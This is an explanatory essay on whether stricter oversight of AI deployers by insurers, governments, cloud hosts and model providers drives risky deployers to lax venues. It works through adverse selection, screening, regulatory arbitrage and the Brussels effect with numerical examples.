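# Will the Riskiest AI Deployers Concentrate Where Oversight Is Weakest?

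## Who oversees AI deployers, and what adverse selection means

An AI deployer is a person or organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system. Banks, hospitals, software start-ups and lone fraudsters can all be deployers. Insurers, governments, cloud hosts and the companies that supply AI models oversee deployers by setting terms on which they may operate. These bodies mostly set their terms separately, so a deployer that dislikes one body's terms can look for another's. The most dangerous deployers may do this and end up together where the terms are loosest. That would be a version of adverse selection, a problem that economists first analysed in used cars and insurance.

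A venue is any insurer, jurisdiction, cloud host or model provider whose terms a deployer can operate under. A strict venue checks and restricts deployers more than their alternatives do, and a lax venue does so less. A venue can therefore become lax without changing anything, because other venues become stricter.

The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as one who uses an AI system under its own authority, and a "provider" as one who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A start-up selling an agent under its own brand is therefore a provider under the Act, even if another company trained the underlying model. The wider sense of "deployer" includes both providers and deployers as the Act defines them.

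### Four kinds of venue

A hypothetical firm of fifteen people sells households an AI agent for managing money. Customers connect their bank accounts, and the agent pays bills, moves savings and suggests investment funds. The firm pays a model provider for access to the model inside the agent and runs its own software on a cloud host's computers. Its turnover is €2 million a year, and the accounts the agent can access hold perhaps €40 million.

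An insurer can charge this firm more, attach conditions to its cover, or exclude part of what it does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a fuller list: deductibles (the first part of any loss, paid by the policyholder), premiums fitted to the individual client, monitoring, required safety practices, refusal to insure, and refusal to pay a claim when the client has broken the policy's terms. Trout works at a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the idea that insurers make good regulators, but the list is standard. The firm would probably look to technology errors-and-omissions cover, which, as the law firm Fenwick explains, can pay for liability arising from software failures. A general liability policy would cover less, even without the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), a standard clause that removes cover for bodily injury and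 property damage arising from generative AI.

How much an insurer's refusal hurts a firm depends on whether the firm can trade without cover. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that for many American businesses an uninsurable activity is in effect forbidden, since business customers routinely turn away suppliers who cannot prove they have cover. It gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude; nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted. Households, however, do not ask the maker of a budgeting app for proof of insurance, though a bank that partners with the firm might.

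Governments can use permits, fines and bans. A financial regulator can require a licence before anyone gives investment advice. Under *Article 99* of the AI Act, authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaching the duties of a provider or deployer. The maximum is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small companies, so our firm, with a turnover of €2 million, could be fined at most €60,000 for a breach of duty. Some of those duties are not yet in force. For example, a feature that decides who deserves a loan would count as credit assessment, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists among the high-risk uses whose rules lawmakers have postponed. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026,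 gives 2 December 2027 as the date those rules start to apply.

A model provider oversees its customers through its terms of service, which it can enforce by cutting them off. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, requires a qualified person to review any personalised recommendation to buy or sell particular investments before it goes out as advice, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it. Our firm would therefore have to employ a reviewer if it suggested funds. Anthropic monitors use, and can warn a customer it suspects of a violation or slow, suspend or end that customer's access. The rules differ between providers. Under OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, users of ChatGPT Agent should not automate stock trading or other investment transactions.

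Cloud hosts also have terms of service, and they can run know-your-customer checks to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before serving them. US officials have proposed making such checks compulsory for some cloud customers. Anthropic also applies its policy to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, so our firm would still have to provide a human reviewer if it changed hosts. It could avoid that requirement by switching to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The cloud host could then still switch the agent off, but the model provider could not. If the firm ran the model on its own computers, neither could.

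### Hidden information and adverse selection

Hidden information exists when one side of a deal knows something that matters to the other side but that the other cannot observe. Our firm's engineers may know that the agent pays a forged invoice every few weeks, while an insurer reading the firm's application does not. The gap seems unusually wide for AI. According to CSIS, insurers cannot see which models their clients run, what they use them for, or whether the safety controls that clients describe exist.

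Hidden information can lead to adverse selection, in which riskier parties are more likely to take up an offer because they know their own risk better than the other side does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the award of the economics Nobel to George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, also uses "hidden information" for the cause and "adverse selection" for the consequence.

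The founding example of adverse selection is the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). In the paper's example, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, less than the price. The same problem arises at any price *p*, because the average quality is *p*/2, which is worth only ¾*p* to a buyer, so nobody buys.

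Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why people over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. Insurers did not simply raise the price to match the risk, he argued, because each increase would leave applicants who were more certain they would need the cover and who would therefore cost more to insure. Economists call this process unravelling. Safer buyers leave the pool, the price rises, and more buyers leave. The process may stop partway or empty the market.

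Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, give a set of numbers that shows how fragile a pool can be, and it carries over to AI firms. Suppose 100 firms sell money-handling agents:

| Firms | Number | Expected claims per firm | Most each would pay for cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Ordinary | 60 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Careful | 30 | $4,000 | $7,500 |

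If insurers cannot tell the firms apart, competition pushes the premium down to the average cost, $6,200, and all 100 buy. Suppose insurers then learn to identify the ordinary firms, perhaps because they all sell to businesses, and offer them a separate price of $5,000. The premium for the other 40 rises to their average cost, $8,000. That is more than the careful firms will pay, so the insurers' better information leaves the most careful firms in the market without cover. The premium for the ten reckless firms then climbs to $20,000, which they accept.

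A venue screens applicants when it uses tests, questions or contract terms to sort them by risk. Some screening is direct. CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Other screening works through choice, an idea that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits to Stiglitz and Michael Rothschild. For example, an insurer offers full cover at a high premium and partial cover, with a deductible, at a low one. A firm that expects to claim often will pay extra to avoid the deductible, so the insurer can learn from its choice about risk that the application form did not show.

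Selection can also be advantageous, meaning that the more careful parties are more likely to take up an offer. Einav and Finkelstein attribute this to differences in temperament, since a person who dislikes risk may both buy more insurance and drive more slowly. A cautious founder might likewise seek out an insurer, readily accept its audit, and run a safer agent than rivals who never applied.

An insurer pays for its clients' mistakes, so a worse set of clients forces it to raise its prices. Unravelling requires this link between who buys and what they cost to serve, and the link does not transfer easily to the other venues. A cloud host, for example, spends about the same on electricity for a reckless customer as for a careful one. Unless the harm comes back to it through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation, a lax host can fill up with reckless customers without having a reason to raise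 its prices.

### Who comes, and how they behave once there

Selection concerns who turns up at a venue, whereas moral hazard means taking less care afterwards because someone else bears part of the loss. If our firm stops checking large payments by hand once it is insured, that is moral hazard, even if the firm was the most careful applicant of the year. The same problem can arise without an insurer. Trout points out that a judgment-proof firm, one with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, faces the same temptation because it can't lose more than it owns. Our firm could be in this position, since its agent can access about €40 million of other people's money.

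Adverse selection and moral hazard are hard to tell apart in data. If insured firms cause more losses than uninsured ones, they may have been riskier from the start, or they may have become careless once insured. Einav and Finkelstein warn that the standard test, which compares the claims of people with more and less insurance, cannot separate these explanations. Finding no difference is also ambiguous, because careful buyers who become less careful once insured can end up with claims similar to everyone else's.

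The distinction matters for oversight. If reckless firms gather at a lax cloud host, closing the host leaves them as reckless as before, and some will reopen elsewhere. If ordinary firms become reckless because nobody at the host checks them, moving them to a strict host would make them safer. Trout also distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity. An agent that makes half as many errors per payment but handles ten times as many payments does five times the damage.

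### Concentration and displacement

The claim that risk will end up at the lax venues can mean that those venues hold more than their share of it (concentration) or that tighter oversight elsewhere caused it to move there (displacement).

The concentration ratio measures the first by dividing a venue's share of all expected harm by its share of all deployers. A venue with 20% of deployers and 60% of expected harm scores 60/20, or 3. Its average deployer is expected to do three times as much harm as the average across all venues, and six times as much as the average deployer elsewhere, because the other 80% of deployers account for only 40% of expected harm. Smaller venues can reach higher scores. The maximum is 5 for a venue with 20% of deployers and 50 for one with 2%, so a high score at a tiny venue may involve very little harm.

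The displacement rate is the share of the activity excluded by a strict venue that continues at a lax one. Suppose a model provider starts to require human approval of large payments, and 50 equally busy firms don't meet the requirement. Twenty hire reviewers and stay. The provider cuts off the other 30. Twelve of them continue with a laxer provider and 18 stop. The displacement rate is 12/30, or 40%. Dividing by all 50 firms would give 24%, so it is worth checking which denominator a reported rate uses. The rule can still reduce total harm at a 40% rate. If the excluded firms had all been equally harmful, the 12 that continued would each have to do two and a half times as much harm as before to cancel the gain from the 18 that stopped, even without counting the 20 firms that improved.

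Concentration can exist without displacement. A risky trade may have grown up in a lax jurisdiction and never applied anywhere else, or ordinary firms there may have become careless because checks were lacking. Displacement without concentration also happens, when excluded firms scatter across many venues or join a large one where most customers are harmless. The two claims also need different evidence. A snapshot of where firms are is enough to show concentration, while showing displacement requires data from before and after oversight was tightened and some estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

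Commentary on AI often assumes that developers move to jurisdictions with weaker rules without checking whether they have. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who docked further along the coast to avoid a king's tax, and warns that developers facing burdensome audits "might move" to jurisdictions with fewer rules. That may well be right, but the essay doesn't count any developers who have moved, and the rules would differ between jurisdictions even if none had.

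### What "riskiest" can mean

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Multiplying the two gives expected harm, the quantity in the concentration ratio, but very different deployers can have the same expected harm. A firm with a one-in-ten chance each year of a $100,000 error has an expected harm of $10,000 a year, and so does a firm with a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of a $100 million disaster. An insurer will treat the two firms differently because its payouts are capped. CSIS puts the upper limit on today's specialist AI cover at $25–50 million per client. With a $50 million limit, an insurer would expect to pay out $10,000 a year on the first firm but only $5,000 on the second, so it could charge the second firm half the premium.

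People also call a deployer risky because of what it intends. A fraudster who uses an agent to empty bank accounts intends harm, but an honest company with a million customers and a bad bug may cause more. When setting a fine under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and how far the company cooperated.

A strict venue most directly repels deployers that are unwilling to be inspected. Some firms refuse inspection because they have something to hide. Others have promised their clients confidentiality, or cannot spare the staff. Strictness will sort deployers by danger if the firms that refuse are mostly dangerous. But if most of them are small or bound by confidentiality, a strict venue could lose many customers and hardly reduce its risk. No one could tell which had happened just by counting the departures.

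There are three views of what happens when a venue tightens its terms, and they differ on these points. The first is that tightening drives the riskiest deployers to lax venues, where they gather and do harm with less oversight than before. The second is that strict venues keep most of their business, and may attract more, because deployers benefit from operating where others trust them. The third is that the riskiest deployers were never under the strict venues' oversight, so tightening does little to move them.

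## The case that tightening drives risk toward lax venues

Economists have described three mechanisms that can concentrate the riskiest parties in a market. Safer buyers may leave a shared insurance pool. Strict terms may repel the parties that find them most burdensome. Applicants rejected by one lender or host may go to another. Governments can add to this concentration when they compete for business by offering lighter rules.

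### Unravelling

Suppose five deployers want liability cover for the coming year. Their expected losses are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 (in thousands of dollars), and each would pay up to 20% more than its own expected loss. Each deployer knows its own expected loss, but the insurer knows only the average, so it starts with a premium of 30.

| Premium | Who buys, by expected loss | Buyers' average loss |
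|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30, 40 and 50 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 and 50 | 45 |
| 45 | 40 and 50 | 45 |

The two safest deployers would pay at most 12 and 24, so they never buy. The insurer loses money on the other three and raises the premium to 40. The deployer with an expected loss of 30 then leaves, because it would pay only 36. The premium rises to 45 and stays there, because the safest remaining deployer would pay up to 48. If deployers would pay only 5% above their expected losses, that deployer would pay at most 42 and would leave too, and the riskiest would be alone in the pool at a premium of 50. In other cases the spiral leaves no buyers, as in Akerlof's used-car example.

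Einav and Finkelstein point out that a pool can keep its members if they dislike risk enough or if their hidden risks are similar enough. In this example, the pool would keep three members only if deployers were willing to pay a third more than their expected losses, and all five only if they were willing to pay three times their expected losses. But if expected losses ran only from 28 to 32, the pool would keep everyone if deployers were willing to pay 20% more than their expected losses, since the premium would be 30 and even the safest deployer would pay up to 33.6.

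Einav and Finkelstein illustrate adverse selection with three curves, ranking buyers from most to least willing to pay. The demand curve shows what each buyer would pay, the marginal-cost curve shows what each is expected to cost the insurer, and the average-cost curve shows the mean expected cost of everyone up to that point in the ranking. In most markets, a customer's willingness to pay does not affect the cost of supplying the product. In insurance, the buyers willing to pay the most are also the most expensive to cover, so marginal cost falls along the ranking and average cost stays above it.

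Competition sets the premium where demand meets average cost, but whether a deployer is worth insuring depends on what that deployer itself is expected to cost. The deployer with an expected loss of 30 would pay up to 36, so both it and an insurer would gain from a sale at any price in between. But the insurer can't tell this deployer from the two riskier ones, so it can't offer a premium of 36 to this one alone. All three would buy at that premium, and the insurer would collect 108 and expect to pay out 120. The spiral can take years, since many health insurers set each year's premium from the previous year's claims.

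A strict insurer can start this process among its rivals' customers. Suppose that business customers insist on cover, so all five deployers, with expected losses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, have to buy it, and every insurer charges the average, 30. One insurer then begins to inspect deployers' systems and charges each deployer its own expected loss. The deployers with expected losses of 10 and 20 move there. The other insurers must now charge 40, so the deployer with an expected loss of 30 moves too. Their premium rises to 45, and the deployer with an expected loss of 40 leaves, so only the riskiest deployer remains with them. If each deployer must also pay 6 for its inspection, the deployer with an expected loss of 40 stays, because moving would cost it 46 instead of 45. In both cases, the riskiest deployers end up with insurers that changed only their prices.

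People who work on AI insurance expect something like this. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that an insurer that selects its clients badly will end up with many high-risk policyholders who know they have a bargain. Several of Trout's co-authors work for insurers, which gives them expertise but also a commercial interest. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a mathematical study of insurance for AI agents, lists two symptoms of adverse selection. Low-risk users abandon pooled prices, as in the example above, and high-risk users buy policies with high limits.

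### Sorting by contract

The choice of a high coverage limit can reveal how risky an insurance buyer is, as can the choice of a deductible. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), Rothschild and Stiglitz worked out what happens when insurers compete on the amount of cover as well as the price.

In their model, no single policy for all firms can last. If careful and reckless firms all hold the same policy at the same price, a rival can offer slightly less cover for slightly less money. Careful firms switch because they rarely claim and so lose little from the reduced cover, while reckless firms stay. The original policy broke even on the mixture of firms, so it loses money once the careful ones leave.

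If the market settles at all, it settles on two policies. As an illustration, suppose each firm has $101,000 and an accident would cost it $74,000. A reckless firm has a 50% chance of an accident and a careful one a 10% chance. Each values money by its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk: falling from 100 to 64 hurts as much as falling from 64 to 36. In thousands of dollars, the choices are:

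| Policy | Premium | Payout after an accident | Firm keeps if no accident | Firm keeps after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 101 | 27 |
| Full cover, priced for reckless firms | 37 | 74 | 64 | 64 |
| Limited cover, priced for careful firms | 1 | 10 | 100 | 36 |

A reckless firm with the limited policy has an even chance of keeping 100 or 36. That is worth (10 + 6)/2 = 8, the same as the certain 64 it would keep with full cover, so it would prefer full cover if the limit were even slightly lower. The limited policy is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 to a careful firm, well above the 8 it would get from full cover at the reckless firms' price. The two types therefore choose different policies, even though the insurer cannot tell them apart.

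The separation leaves the careful firms worse off. If they could prove that they were careful, they could insure the whole loss of 74 for 7.4, but instead they get a payout of only 10. The reckless firms gain nothing from this, since they would pay 37 even if they were alone in the market. Rothschild and Stiglitz observe that everyone could be better off if the high-risk customers admitted to being high-risk.

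The market may not settle, however. Suppose that only 2 firms in 100 are reckless. Expected claims under full cover then total 2 × 37 + 98 × 7.4, or just under 800, so an insurer could offer everyone full cover for 8 per firm. Reckless firms would take it, and so would careful ones, because keeping a certain 93 is worth 9.64 to them, more than their separate policy is. That offer would draw firms away from the two separate policies, but because it is a single policy for everyone, a rival could then draw firms away from it. No set of policies is safe from a competitor, so the market has no equilibrium. If 20 firms in 100 were reckless, full cover for everyone would cost 13.3 per firm, the careful firms would refuse it, and the separate policies would survive.

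Rothschild and Stiglitz found that no equilibrium exists when high-risk customers are few, when the two groups' risks are close, or when risks vary continuously. This matters for AI because a venue may well face a few dangerous deployers among many ordinary ones. Later economists proposed ways around the problem. *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, 2018) shows that an equilibrium always exists once insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) built a different model of competition, partly because the original so often has no equilibrium. Charles Wilson's model assumes that insurers foresee which policies their rivals will withdraw, which allows a policy shared by both groups to survive. In theory, then, whether strict terms separate high-risk from low-risk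 customers depends on what competitors know and how they expect each other to react.

Other venues can sort deployers in a similar way. Suppose a model provider requires customers to pause an agent after every serious error and pay $2,000 for a review. A careful firm with two such errors a year pays $4,000, and a reckless one with twenty pays $40,000. If the provider's model is worth $10,000 a year more to each firm than the best alternative, the careful firm stays and the reckless firm leaves, without the provider having to find out which is which. Strict terms sort deployers by danger only if they cost dangerous deployers more. A flat fee, for example, would drive out both firms at $12,000 a year and neither at $8,000.

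The sorting is more worrying at a cloud host or model provider than at an insurer because a lax host charges a reckless firm the same as everyone else. In the insurance example, the reckless firm pays 37 for its risk, which gives it a reason to become safer if the insurer will reward the improvement.

### The flow of rejects

A strict venue's tests can push risk toward lax venues by rejecting deployers who would not otherwise have chosen one. In *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, Broecker (1990) studied banks that each run an independent, imperfect test on loan applicants. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, so the average quality of borrowers falls.

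The same arithmetic applies to cloud hosts. Suppose 100 firms apply to a strict host and 20 are high-risk. The host's test catches 80% of the high-risk firms and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. The host rejects 16 high-risk firms and 8 ordinary ones, so two-thirds of the 24 rejected firms are high-risk. A lax host also has 100 applicants, 20 of them high-risk, and accepts them all. If it then takes in the 24 rejected firms, its high-risk share rises from 20% to 29% (36 of 124), while the strict host's share falls to about 5% (4 of 76).

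Even without a lax host, high-risk firms can get in by trying often enough. If several hosts run equally good but independent tests, and each rejected firm keeps applying, the results for the same 100 firms are:

| Number of hosts | High-risk firms that get in somewhere (of 20) | High-risk share of all firms that get in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% |
| 2 | 7 | 8% |
| 5 | 13 | 14% |
| 10 | 18 | 18% |

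The table depends on the tests being independent. If every host looks for the same warning signs, a firm that fails once will probably fail again, and trying more hosts does little to improve its chances. Hosts that check only a payment card and a company address are likely to make much the same mistakes, while those that rely on their own staff's judgement may differ more.

Broecker also found that if all banks charge the same interest rate, each has a reason to undercut the others to attract better borrowers. Good applicants tend to pass several banks' tests and can take the cheapest offer, so a bank that charges more gets more of the applicants who had no other choice. Lenders call this a winner's curse, because a bank may win a customer only because others turned the customer down. Gorton and He (2005), in *Bank Credit Cycles*, argue that one bank's private information about borrowers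 harms rival lenders in this way, and that banks' reactions to one another's screening produce periodic credit crunches. Their argument suggests a limit on how long a lax venue stays lax. A bank that receives its rivals' rejects loses money on bad loans and so has a reason to investigate borrowers more carefully, but a cloud host that pays nothing for its customers' misdeeds lacks that incentive.

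The lax host may also lose its ordinary customers. Akerlof counted the honest business that dishonest traders drive away as part of the cost of dishonesty. If banks and email services began to distrust anything from the lax host, and 50 of its 88 ordinary customers left as a result, its high-risk share would rise from 29% to 49% even if no new high-risk customers joined.

None of this shows that total harm rises. The two hosts have 40 high-risk firms between them both before and after the strict host introduces its test. As with the model provider's rule on large payments, the outcome depends on how many of the excluded firms continue and how much more harm they then do. If a high-risk firm does $10,000 of harm a year at the strict host and $15,000 at the lax one, perhaps because nobody there monitors it, the test increases total harm only if more than two-thirds of the rejected high-risk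 firms move.

### Governments that compete for business

Rothschild and Stiglitz suggested that their analysis might also apply to people choosing among communities based on the taxes and public services each offers. Firms can choose among jurisdictions in the same way. Unlike a bank, which loses money on bad loans, a jurisdiction may profit from accepting risky firms.

Suppose an AI firm would bring a small country €5 million a year in wages and taxes and cause €8 million a year of harm, nine-tenths of it to people abroad. The country gains €5 million and bears only €0.8 million of the harm, so it has a reason to welcome the firm even though the total harm exceeds the benefit. If a second country makes the same calculation, each can try to attract the firm by offering lighter rules than the other. Writers on regulation call this competition a race to the bottom, and a firm's use of the differences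 between jurisdictions regulatory arbitrage.

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, gives the most developed version of this argument about AI. It describes a game in three steps. First, a government regulates a technology within its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rules by moving the activity to a less demanding jurisdiction while still hoping to serve customers in the original country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules to conduct abroad.

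Evading regulation is hard for a carmaker, because a government can stop its cars at the border, and much easier for a company that delivers its service over the internet. Lancieri and colleagues give Google Books as an example. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the "fair use" defence in copyright law protected it, and also offered the service to Europeans. Because the scanning took place outside the European Union, Google avoided liability for it under EU copyright law.

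In a second version of the game, companies share some of the profit from moving with the country that receives them, which encourages that country to keep its rules light. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which promoted its low taxes and light regulation. As technology companies settled there and hired local staff at high salaries, Ireland had more reason to accommodate them, while other EU members bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched some of the incentives. In a ProMarket article, Lancieri and colleagues applied the idea to the United States, where President Trump's executive order of January 2025 cancelled several AI safety measures. They wrote that companies might take the order as an invitation to move operations there.

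Tshilidzi Marwala adds in an essay for the United Nations University that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage, so the safest choice for a developer might be the most dangerous for society. He also notes that large multinationals can afford the lawyers and compliance staff to work under dozens of regimes, while small companies often can't. This fits the argument less well, because it would make small firms the most likely to avoid a strict jurisdiction, whether or not they were dangerous.

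Arbitrage may be possible even under a single law. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Member states run their own sandboxes, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will exploit perceived differences between them, so that some attract far more interest than others.

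In 2023, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips through the cloud. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan (2023) opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, partly because it would shift demand to less regulated countries. American cloud companies might also respond to a ban by transferring ownership of their overseas data centres to foreign firms outside the reach of US rules. Heim and Egan instead proposed know-your-customer checks on the very largest users and restrictions aimed at particular organisations of concern.

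Industry lawyers make the same argument against regulation in general. Danny Tobey, who leads the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, compares heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells somewhere else. A squeezed balloon keeps all its air, so the comparison assumes a displacement rate close to 100%. Heim and Egan's argument would hold at a much lower rate. They worry that a ban would make the United States lose sight of what large customers are doing, and even a modest shift would have that effect.

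Except for the historical cases in Lancieri and colleagues, these are predictions. But they consider evasion "relatively rare", even among firms that sell digital goods, partly because firms know governments can respond.

### What has to be true

Unravelling requires deployers to know more about their own risk than insurers do, and there are signs that they do. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, think their policyholders manage AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey say they have a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But a firm that admits to weak governance may still not know how often its agent will fail, in which case it can't tell whether an insurer is underpricing its risk.

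Rothschild and Stiglitz argue that customers can sort themselves by risk without knowing their own risk accurately, as long as riskier and safer customers differ in some trait that affects what they buy and insurers discover the connection. Similarly, a founder in a hurry might skip safety tests and avoid a strict host without ever estimating the danger.

Such traits can also reverse the pattern in insurance. Trout discusses research on overconfident buyers, who underestimate their risk and so want less cover than they should. If the riskiest AI firms are overconfident, insurers will attract the careful ones, and the pool will not unravel. But the overconfident firms would still be outside the insurers' oversight, and they would probably consider a strict host's audits a waste of money too. Overconfidence therefore undermines the unravelling argument but only slightly weakens the claim that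 risky deployers collect where checks are few. Deployers rejected by a strict venue can also move to a lax one without knowing how risky they are, because the strict venue's test screens them out.

Deployers must also be able to move easily. A firm that changes model providers has to test its agent again, and one that changes cloud hosts has to transfer its data. Heim and Egan expected distance to slow any move away from American cloud companies, because nearby data centres respond faster and some countries restrict where companies may send data. Moving abroad also may not free a deployer from its home country's rules. Google could scan books in America because copyright law depends on where the copying takes place, but if a firm manages European households' money, any harm it causes them occurs in Europe, wherever its servers are. Governments have applied their laws abroad in such cases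 before. American and European competition authorities prosecute foreign cartels that raise prices in their markets, and after a court ruled that Microsoft need not hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018 to require American companies to produce such data.

Finally, a lax venue must have room for the newcomers. If the lax host in the earlier example could take only 10 of the 24 rejects, the displacement rate could not exceed 42%. Capacity can constrain the largest users. In 2023, Heim and Egan noted, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the cloud company, and training a model large enough to trigger their proposed checks would have cost at least $350 million. A fifteen-person firm that rents a few chips to run a finished model needs far less capacity, and an open-weight model can be copied without limit.

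## The case that strict venues keep the business or attract it

A deployer may lose more by leaving a strict venue than it saves. Its best customers may live there, or may pay more for a product that has passed a hard test. Careful firms may also want insurance and audits more than reckless firms do.

### Access to a large market

In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect". California set tougher limits on car exhaust than other American states, carmakers met them to keep selling there, and stricter limits spread to the rest of the country. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union can similarly shape world markets without other governments' cooperation. Companies adapt to EU rules to sell to Europeans, and often follow the same rules elsewhere because one product is cheaper to make than two.

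Bradford (2021) gave five conditions for this effect in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) adapted them to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* and used the European Commission's draft AI Act to judge how well the EU met them.

| Bradford's condition | How the EU met it for AI, according to Siegmann and Anderljung |
|---|---|
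| A large consumer market | At least 15% of the world AI market |
| The capacity to write and enforce rules | High in general, less certain for AI |
| The political will to make rules strict | Stricter than the United States, though perhaps not than China |
| Targets that cannot move away | European consumers would probably stay, but suppliers might bring them fewer products |
| Production that is hard to divide by market | True of some AI products only |

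Siegmann and Anderljung add that a market's rules spread abroad only if international companies serve that market and apply its rules elsewhere. EU chemical rules spread because the chemical industry is global, while EU rules for the metal industry, which is mostly regional, did not.

A company facing new EU rules must decide whether to stay in Europe and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. Suppose an AI company earns €20 million a year in Europe and €80 million in other markets. Complying costs €8 million a year in Europe, so the company stays and keeps €12 million. Selling the compliant version elsewhere would require another €4 million in checks, leaving €76 million from those markets. Selling the old version there would leave €73 million, because maintaining two versions costs €7 million, so the company sells the compliant version everywhere. If maintaining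 a second version cost only €2 million, the company would sell both.

A second version costs most when a rule changes something early in development, such as how a company trains its model, and little when the rule only requires telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules would probably spread for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but not for credit assessment, because few companies check credit in more than one country. They thought bans were unlikely to spread, except by making a practice less respectable. A ban leaves a company with no compliant product to sell elsewhere, so the Brussels effect is weakest for the uses that the EU considers most dangerous.

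The effect also starts from a small share of the market. The Commission estimated that high-risk systems would make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. If the EU has 15% of the world market, the high-risk rules directly cover about 1–2% of it.

Since 2022 the EU has looked less willing and less able to impose those rules quickly. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026) links the delay to technical standards that were unlikely to be ready before late 2026. The Commission also hoped its wider package of digital rule changes would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. But Parliament and the member states restored some of the duties the Commission wanted to drop, and proposed a new ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images.

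California has become a second source of strict rules. Its law SB 53 requires large AI developers to reduce risks, and the researcher Wenlong Li calls the state's influence a "New California Effect". That influence may not last, because in December 2025 the US president ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

The market-access argument is strongest when rules apply based on where the customer is. Bradford argues that consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can move when rules become burdensome. The AI Act, for example, covers systems whose output people use in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company can still stop serving Europeans, and AI companies have delayed some products in the EU.

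For a cloud host or model provider, the nearest equivalent to a resident population is a service that deployers cannot easily replace. A provider whose model is clearly the best can impose strict terms and keep most of its customers, but they can leave more easily once a rival or an open-weight model catches up.

### Strictness as a signal

A deployer may also choose a strict venue to show that it can meet the venue's terms. Bradford gives the example of companies that list their shares on a stock exchange with tougher reporting requirements. The legal scholar John Coffee called this "bonding". When a company from a country with weak investor protection lists in New York, it accepts American disclosure rules and the risk of American lawsuits. Investors should then pay more for its shares, because its controlling owners will find it harder to take money from the company.

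In 2004 Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz compared foreign companies using Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its assets. At the end of 1997, companies with shares cross-listed in the United States had ratios 16.5% higher than other companies from the same countries. For those listed on the major American exchanges, the premium was 37%.

Economists disagree about how much of the premium comes from the stricter rules. Companies with good prospects have more reason to raise money abroad, and investors would value them highly anyway. Juan Carlos Gozzi, Ross Levine and Sergio Schmukler found that companies' valuations rose before and during the year they entered foreign markets, then fell. If owners had started treating investors better and kept doing so, valuations should have stayed up. Jordan Siegel found that American authorities and small shareholders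 rarely enforced the law against foreign companies. In Mexico, some insiders exploited this, while companies that kept a clean reputation through a downturn later found it easier to raise money. Siegel concluded that reputation explained the benefits of cross-listing better than the law did.

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz explained the premium partly by who chooses to list. Controlling owners list in New York when they gain more from cheaper finance than they lose by giving up the chance to enrich themselves, so the owners who take the most from their companies have the least reason to list. If AI deployers behave similarly, a strict venue could attract plenty of good business while the worst deployers stay away.

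*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) summarises a similar idea from banking theory. In a model by Alan Morrison and Lucy White, a bank that wins a tough regulator's approval can raise more deposits. The fifteen-person firm from the first section might likewise submit to a strict host's audit to win a bank as a partner.

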